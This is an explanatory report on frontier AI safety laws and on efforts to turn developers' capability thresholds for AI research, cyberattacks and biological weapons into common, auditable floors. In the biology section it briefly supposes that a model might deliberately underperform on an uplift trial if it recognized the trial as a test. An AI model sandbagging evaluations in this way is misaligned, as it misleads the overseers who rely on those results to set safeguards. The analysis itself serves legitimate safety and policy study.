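New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The change shows that two states can align their terms. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, published on Mondaq, gives New York's original threshold as 100 deaths, while Anterola and colleagues report that the law now uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Both laws also set a threshold of $1 billion in damage.

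Like California, New York lets companies set their own thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk says the framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company could probably use much the same document in both states.

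New York differs in that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, will administer the law and have the power to write rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state attorney general can also enforce parts of the law. If the new office's authority extends far enough, it could one day specify what a framework has to explain about a threshold, or in what form. That would make descriptions easier to compare without a new law, but it can't be counted on until the office exists and has published something.

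The federal government may remove both laws before they produce any common terms. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and neither Congress nor the courts appear to have overturned either law by early December 2026. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which probably makes it harder to pass a bill that simply cancels state rules.

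A federal law could help by setting a single national definition of catastrophic risk, which developers would find easier to work with than fifty state ones. A federal agency would also have more technical staff than a state office. But a federal law that overrode state rules without replacing them would leave the United States with no statutory definition and no legal duty to publish thresholds. RAISE already allows for federal terms in incident reporting, where the new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative.

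### What formal standards could add

Engineers in other dangerous industries settled much of this vocabulary long ago. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the work, and Ziosi, the first author, had been a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the EU Code.

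Most steps in a safety framework have a counterpart in the standards:

| Term in the standards | Meaning | Counterpart in the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | The terms on which an organization judges how serious a risk is | Capability thresholds, such as High |
| Risk analysis | Understanding a risk and working out its level | Tests of the model, and threat modelling |
| Risk evaluation | Comparing that level with the criteria | Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold |
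| Risk treatment | Changing the risk | Safeguards |

AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which belongs to the analysis stage in the standards, so an engineer trained on ISO documents could easily misread a system card.

Standards and AI frameworks differ more fundamentally in what their thresholds measure. Risk criteria in the standards refer to how severe and how likely an outcome is. Aviation, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Ziosi and colleagues found that the AI frameworks connect thresholds to risk only implicitly. A threshold describes an ability, and the developer rarely explains how likely and how severe the associated harm would be.

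This leaves it unclear whether a company's own levels are consistent with one another. At the time, Anthropic had thresholds named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, but a model past one was not necessarily as dangerous as a model past the other. The same question applies to OpenAI, which uses Critical in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Outsiders have even less reason to assume that levels match between companies.

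The comparison also shows that careful readers can easily misread the labels. Ziosi and colleagues write that Anthropic's thresholds are "called 'AI Safety Levels'", although Anthropic had restricted that name to safeguards a year earlier.

Developers would not get shared terms by adopting the existing standards, which define risk in different ways. ISO 31000, the general standard, calls it the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the standard for medical devices combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The standards are also abstract, and most contain nothing like the early-warning tests that developers use to decide when to look more closely at a model. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, while Anthropic published five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026 and changed two of its thresholds along the way. A standard that adopted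 Anthropic's wording in January would have been out of date by the summer.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the two traditions. A developer would keep its capability thresholds but justify each one, state its uncertainty, and link it to a likelihood and a severity so that people could compare tiers. This seems like the right aim, but it depends on estimates that developers cannot yet make with much confidence.

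The official standards bodies have not got that far. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI published a general AI vocabulary in 2022 and guidance on AI risk management in 2023, before most developers had a safety framework, and neither defines a capability threshold. In Europe, the committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards to support the AI Act, but the Commission asked it to work on high-risk systems, and that work fell behind schedule. Under the Act, companies may rely on the Code only until a European harmonized standard exists for the models it covers, and JTC 21's existing assignment does not include one.

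In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework gives organizations a common process but lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's later draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models covers threats much closer to those in the developers' frameworks, but it too sets no common threshold. As of early December 2026, none of these bodies appears to have published a shared scale of capability levels. Developers therefore have little to cite on thresholds when they explain, as SB 53 requires, how they use standards.

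### Who could object to a threshold that is too high?

The three sets of rules now call for fairly similar disclosures from companies, and they differ most in who can question those disclosures.

| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common list of dangers | Four systemic risks | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Similar to California's after the amendment |
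| Common figure for harm | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | The same figures |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Common test of a model | None | None | None |
| Who can check | The AI Office, with full documents and the power to test models | The attorney general, and anyone who reads the published framework | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general |
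| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

The rules also differ in which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so a model between the two could need a framework in Europe but not in California.

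Two developers could follow all these rules even if one strengthens its safeguards when a model would let one novice in 1,000 make a biological weapon, and the other waits until a model would let half of them do so. Both would have listed the danger, published a threshold based on a model's abilities and promised to act on it.

California's attorney general could sue B for ignoring its threshold or for misleading the public about it, but probably not for setting it so high. New York's position will depend on the rules its new office writes. The AI Office has the strongest case, because B would have to justify its tier and show that the remaining risk is acceptable with a safety margin. An official could reject that argument and order B to reduce the risk. The AI Office would have to make that judgment without a common number, and it has not yet publicly told any developer that a threshold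 is too high.

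## Can different thresholds be converted to one scale?

Some thresholds can be converted to a common scale, but each danger needs its own. The thresholds for automated AI research convert fairly well into a speed of progress. For cyberattacks, the companies could share a test, but converting its results into an amount of harm requires numbers that nobody has measured. For biological weapons, nobody has a suitable test yet.

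Anterola and colleagues reached these results in July 2026, when they tried to derive a common floor for each danger. The floor they propose is a minimum threshold for all developers, with a shared way to measure it. OpenAI could keep High and Anthropic could keep CB-1, or either could set stricter thresholds, but an auditor could run the same test at every company.

### Harm as a common unit

Abilities and protections have no common unit, but people can compare the harm that follows from each. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe thresholds based on such harm. For example, a threshold might say that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider these thresholds more principled than capability thresholds.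 But because risk is so hard to estimate, they want companies to use them mainly to set capability thresholds, not to decide each release.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for making the estimates. The researchers work at SaferAI, and they developed the procedure mostly on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The categories that they suggest for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so researchers keep only the most plausible and important.
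2. Split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using historical records.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its scores on public benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could do a particular benchmark task.
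6. Combine the answers in a simulation that gives a range of possible harm.

The fifth step takes the most work, and one scenario can take the experts up to a month part-time. They estimate alone, discuss their answers and estimate again, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The result is a claim that others can dispute or check, such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in extra damage a year.

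Anterola and colleagues use this structure for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they chose most of the numbers themselves to illustrate the method, without convening the experts or running the simulation. For automated AI research, they measure the speed of the research instead of estimating harm, because faster research could worsen many dangers at once and has no single path to a disaster.

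### Two research thresholds, one extra year

The three companies' thresholds for AI research all refer to the speed of AI progress. The table gives the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared.

| Company | Key words | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "double the rate of progress" | 2 times the baseline | A year |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation's improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | 5 times the pace of 2024 | "Several months" |
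| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Not stated | Not stated |

To compare the first two rows, count progress in normal years. A normal year is the amount of progress that one year brings at the baseline pace. The extra progress from a speed-up is then:

extra progress = (speed − 1) × time in years

At Anthropic's threshold, progress runs at twice the normal pace for a year, which adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of normal progress. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, progress at its threshold runs at five times the normal pace for three months, which also adds (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1 year. Anterola and colleagues show that the two amounts are equal whether ability grows by a constant amount each year or multiplies by a constant factor.

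The result depends on how long "several months" is and on whether the companies' baselines match. If "several months" meant six, OpenAI's threshold would yield two extra years of progress. OpenAI's baseline is the pace of 2024, while Anthropic long used the average from 2018 to 2024. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as that average, five times the 2024 pace would be 7.5 times the average, and three months of it would yield about 1.6 extra years of progress at the average pace.

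The paper also quotes version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4, which took effect 12 days before the paper's date, uses a different baseline, which is the company's fastest past pace without much help from AI. The equality is therefore a reasonable approximation but may not be exact under the current text.

Thresholds that require the same amount of extra progress can still be met at different times. If progress ran at five times the normal pace for three months and then returned to normal, the year's total would be 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 normal years of progress, which would meet both Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed conditions. A steady doubling of the normal pace would meet only Anthropic's.

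Anterola and colleagues chose the later trigger as the floor because a company that has promised to act earlier should have no objection to a later minimum. A model would cross the proposed floor if it made AI progress run at least five times as fast as normal for at least three months. The floor is also consistent with Google DeepMind's wording, because five times is "substantially" faster on any reading.

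### Did Claude Mythos Preview cross the research floor?

Measuring the floor requires a capability score for each model. Anterola and colleagues propose using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The index is useful as long as some of those benchmarks are still hard for the best models, and Epoch AI can add new ones.

An auditor would first calculate the index's normal yearly gain over a fixed past period. If the period kept moving forward, the baseline would rise along with a steady acceleration and hide it. The auditor would then compare a company's newest leading model with one the company released at least three months earlier. If the yearly gain between them is at least five times the normal gain, the company has crossed the floor.

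Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

| | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Days between | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude 3 Opus (122) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 (145) | Claude Mythos Preview (161) | 16 | 134 | 43.6 |

The same 16-point gain took 357 days in the baseline period and 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is 16.4 points per year against 43.6, a ratio of 2.66, which is well below the floor of five. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the floor in those 134 days. The ratio rises to 3.29 if the comparison starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier, but the floor requires a longer interval.

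The scores are approximate because Anterola and colleagues took them from the PDF of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also calculated the index from its own selection of benchmarks, so its scores do not match Epoch AI's public ones. The baseline consists of two models, so an unusually weak or strong score for either would change the ratio.

The ratio also depends on which dates are used. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The gain took 92 days from the release of Opus 4.5 to that date, which gives a ratio of about 3.9. A fair comparison would also use the day staff first had Opus 4.5, which would lower the ratio again. Anterola and colleagues would prefer internal dates, but companies do not always publish them. They acknowledge that a company could delay a release to stay below the floor, and that auditors might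 have to look inside the company to prevent this.

### A floor that triggers late

By the time a company crosses this floor, it has made at least 1.25 normal years of progress in three months. That speed-up happened before the newest model could help with research, so progress will probably become even faster. Anterola and colleagues present the late trigger as an advantage, because every company should be able to accept a floor that never triggers early.

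That is a good reason to expect agreement on the floor, but it weakens the floor as a warning, because five-fold progress would leave little time to build safeguards. Anthropic stated in its November 2026 prospectus amendment that it had met its own threshold of doubled progress. That threshold is far below the proposed floor, so a regulator who relied on the floor alone might have had no reason to act.

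The formula also measures only the speed of progress, while the floor's wording requires a model to cause the speed-up. A company that bought far more computing power could produce the same jump in scores without automating any research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models are also improving unusually fast on tests of AI research, and whether the company's computing power has jumped. They add that faster progress is a reason for more protection whatever the cause, since it gives defenders less time to prepare. This policy is sensible, but it goes beyond what the companies accepted. Anthropic's threshold, for example, requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the speed-up.

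The index will change as Epoch AI replaces benchmarks that become too easy. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope of the index depends little on which benchmarks go into it, but each new set would need checking. Newer models may also gain more than older ones from better software tools or more computing power during a test, which could distort the comparison with the baseline.

Still, this is the most usable of the three conversions, because outsiders can calculate the result from public scores, and anyone who disputes the figures of five times or three months can substitute others without changing the method.

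### A shared test for cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose several increasingly high floors. A model would cross the lowest if it completed the UK AI Security Institute's entire simulated attack on a company network at least some of the time, with every model given the same tools and a limit of 100 million tokens.

They chose "more than never" over a figure such as 5% because no model had finished the simulation before 2026, so the first completions mark a real change in ability. A company would also find it harder to dispute a line between none and some than a particular percentage. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed the floor in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have had the same duty to strengthen safeguards, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold of its own.

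To rule out lucky results, Anterola and colleagues require a confidence interval for the completion rate to lie entirely above zero. This does not really work, because with the statistical method they specify, one completion in the agreed number of attempts is enough. A model that finishes 5% of the time would cross the floor in about 40% of ten-attempt tests and about 64% of twenty-attempt tests. The number of attempts is therefore part of the threshold, and a regulator would have to choose it as carefully as a percentage.

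The floors above this one concern finding and exploiting flaws in real software without help, and carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. For the software floor, Anterola and colleagues suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built from known flaws, but they do not say what score should count as reaching it. The best models they considered succeeded on about 20% of the tasks. These higher floors now matter more than the lowest one, because the leading models of spring 2026 had already crossed it and it presumably no longer distinguishes them.

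### How a test result becomes $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues then estimate how much harm a model past the lowest floor could do. For each type of attack, they calculate expected harm (attempts × chance of success × damage per success) with and without AI, and add up the differences.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but most victims do not report their losses. The calculation then divides the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from common fraud to the disruption of critical infrastructure.

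The row for ransomware attacks on large companies shows the calculation. The assumed baseline without AI is 50,000 attempted attacks a year, half of which succeed and cause $4 million in harm each, for a total of $100 billion. Public access to a model like Mythos Preview is assumed to add 5,000 attempts a year, of which 60% succeed. The 60% is based on Mythos Preview finishing the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. The ten rows together come to $67.9 billion a year.

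How much of this harm would occur depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues express this as exposure, the share of the harm that remains under a given form of release, with ordinary public access set at 100%.

| Form of release | Exposure, averaged over all attacks | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
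| Public access with safety filters | About 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | About 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Close to 0% | Less than $0.01 billion |

The calculation uses $1 billion a year as the reference for too much harm, the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe in California's SB 53. To stay within that limit, safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of the $67.9 billion in harm, leaving about 1.5%. If cybercrime costs the world $100 billion a year, as much as 7% of the harm could remain. If it costs $1 trillion, the limit falls to about 0.7%.

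This is a demanding target. If Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% in OpenAI's jailbreak tests translated directly into exposure, 8.5% of the harm would remain, nearly six times the limit. The rate does not translate directly, since attackers can try again and many of them would have failed anyway, but filters alone are still unlikely to be enough. The developer would also have to control who gets access. To show that it had met the target, it would have to let auditors measure how often its identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get around its monitoring, and how easily someone could steal an account or the weights.

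### What the dollar figures can support

Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure percentages, which nobody has measured, and describe them as audit targets rather than properties of real safeguards. They also chose how many extra attempts AI would cause, and adjusted the ten rows until the total came to $500 billion. They therefore claim firmly only that the estimate for public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion reference. The answer for vetted access could change, because its estimate reaches $0.63 billion if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year.

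They support the firm claim by showing that it holds over the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. But every figure in the model is proportional to that cost, so this check cannot reveal a mistake in the other numbers. Those numbers would together have to be about 68 times too high for the figure for public access to fall below $1 billion, or 14 times too high if the true cost of cybercrime is at the bottom of the range. An error that large seems unlikely but not impossible, given how little anyone knows about how many attacks AI adds.

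Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies that differ about sevenfold. They use the 60% from the simulation, but multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4%. The 60% is probably too high because the simulation has no active defenders. The 8.4% may also be wrong because it relies on numbers from a different kind of attack, and it is far below the 50% that the model assumes for attackers without AI. Anterola and colleagues say they have not resolved the difference.

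Using the lower rate would cut the extra harm from these skilled attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The total would fall only to about $52 billion, because almost three-quarters of the original total comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing and email fraud.

Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never finished the simulation would still cause about $49.9 billion of extra harm a year if the public could use it. This is about 50 times their reference, so the calculation would put the floor much lower than the first completion, where they place it. They reply that the floor does not depend on the dollar figures because it marks an observed change in ability. This defends the floor, but it means that they did not derive it from expected harm, and the conversion to dollars does little more than show why release conditions matter.

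SB 53 applies the $1 billion figure to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total of many small losses, so the two are not directly comparable. Anterola and colleagues say they use the $1 billion only to indicate a rough scale. It is still a very strict limit for a yearly total. $1 billion is 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, and nobody could detect a change that small in crime statistics.

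Rare disasters can also be hard to see in an average. Koessler and colleagues treat expected harm as only one way to express a risk, and note that thresholds for risks to society can treat single large events separately. Murray and colleagues recommend a separate model for extreme events, because their method probably underestimates the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage. A better cyber floor might therefore need two limits, one on total yearly harm and one on the chance of a single very large attack.

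The calculation also leaves out defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Anterola and colleagues tested the effect of AI-assisted defence against high-volume crime. Preventing half of that crime lowers the total to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it leaves about $18 billion, mostly from skilled attacks. They conclude that public access would still be above the reference. That conclusion would need rechecking if defenders also stopped many of the skilled attacks.

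### Why biology has no floor yet

The formula for expected harm works for cyberattacks because researchers can check at least some of its parts against records of real attacks. They cannot do this for any part of the formula when it is applied to biological weapons, because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Experts can estimate how many people try, how often they succeed, and how many people a successful attack would kill, but they have no records to test those estimates against.

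The available tests also focus on the wrong stages. Most cover stages that depend on information, and models already score near the top on several of these tests, while few cover the stages that depend on materials and practical skill. Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, raising an information stage from 90% to 100% increases the overall chance by only a ninth.

The evidence gets weaker as tests come closer to the whole task:

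- **Information:** Leading models score so well on long-form questions about biological threats that the questions no longer separate one model from another.
- **Practical knowledge:** On a test of laboratory problem-solving in virology, the best models score about 52%, against about 22% for human experts. The test still has room to show improvement.
- **The whole task:** In Anthropic's trials with experts, access to Claude Opus 4 raised the scores for participants' plans 1.82 times, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97 times. Anthropic had set a factor of two in advance as its warning level. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

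The trials of the whole task come closest to providing the evidence needed for a floor, but Anthropic published the factors without margins of error, and nobody outside the company can repeat the trials. The groups were small, so the apparent rise and fall may be due to chance. A model might also have deliberately underperformed if it recognized the trial as a test. In 2024, before these models existed, researchers at RAND compared teams that planned attacks with and without AI help and found no significant difference between their plans.

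Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a floor would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the floor if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios, it raised the overall chance of success by more than an agreed factor, such as Anthropic's factor of two. The increase would have to come from the practical stages, because help at the information stages changes the overall chance little.

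This design assumes that the practical stages remain difficult. Automated laboratories and AI tools for designing proteins may be making them easier, and Anterola and colleagues treat the remaining difficulty as something to monitor, not a permanent protection. Their multiplication also underestimates the danger when an attacker has several ways to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance.

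Even a working floor would be set at a higher level of harm than the legal definition of a catastrophe. SB 53's definition covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while Anterola and colleagues set their floor at mass-casualty attacks because the companies' thresholds describe harm on that scale. They want the floor to complement the legal figure.

A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, may produce the missing estimates. The group is studying these risks in connection with the EU AI Act, and SaferAI is responsible for the risk modelling. If several companies accepted the group's estimates, that would remove the main obstacle that Anterola and colleagues identify. The estimates would still be expert opinion that nobody could check against real attacks.

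### Other routes to a comparable standard

No reply to Anterola and colleagues' paper appears to have been published as of early December 2026, but other researchers have proposed different ways to make thresholds comparable.

The January 2026 white paper on cyber thresholds by Jackson and colleagues recommends Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A network for phishing, the paper's worked example, could include how convincing AI-written messages are, how many an attacker can send, and how well filters catch them. When new test results or crime data arrive, researchers update the relevant probabilities, which changes the estimate of the total risk. Jackson and colleagues want numerical thresholds but deliberately do not propose a single definitive one.

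A network can represent connections that Anterola and colleagues leave out, such as the likelihood that a model good at one stage of an attack is also good at the others. It can also include defenders. But a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot easily show attackers and defenders responding to each other. It also needs many more probabilities as it grows. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of 1,024 combinations, and researchers have good data for very few of them.

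*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes that governments decide how severe a harm is tolerable and that each developer be required to show, with a safety case, that its model stays within that limit. Companies could keep their own labels, because the government's limit would be the common standard. Governments would need experts to judge whether each safety case was good enough. The proposal is close to what Anthropic now recommends for the industry, except that governments would set the limit.

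In September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts, members of the teams behind the SaferAI method and the Bayesian proposal published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that the field has no agreed best method. Nobody has checked a risk model for AI catastrophes against real outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. When the data are poor, small changes in the assumptions can produce large changes in the result, and a more detailed model may look more accurate without being so.

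They suggest using several models side by side, as climate scientists do. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, people can trust the answers more. If the answers differ, the comparison shows which assumptions matter most. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks but both show that vetting users prevents more of it than filters do. That would be enough to choose between the safeguards, but not to set a limit in dollars.

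For a threshold, the workshop paper recommends cautious estimates that are more likely to be too high than too low. Many current methods are more likely to produce estimates that are too low, because they add up only the scenarios that researchers have chosen. Anterola and colleagues' cyber figure ignores defenders, which pushes it too high, but autonomous models could launch far more attacks than the calculation allows for, which may push it too low. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

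Researchers can already check some parts of these risk models. Companies run trials that compare what novices can do with and without an AI model, and researchers could compare those results with the experts' estimates for the same task. The workshop paper suggests that developers supply the basic risk models and outside evaluators test and challenge them, provided that no organization audits a model it helped a developer build.
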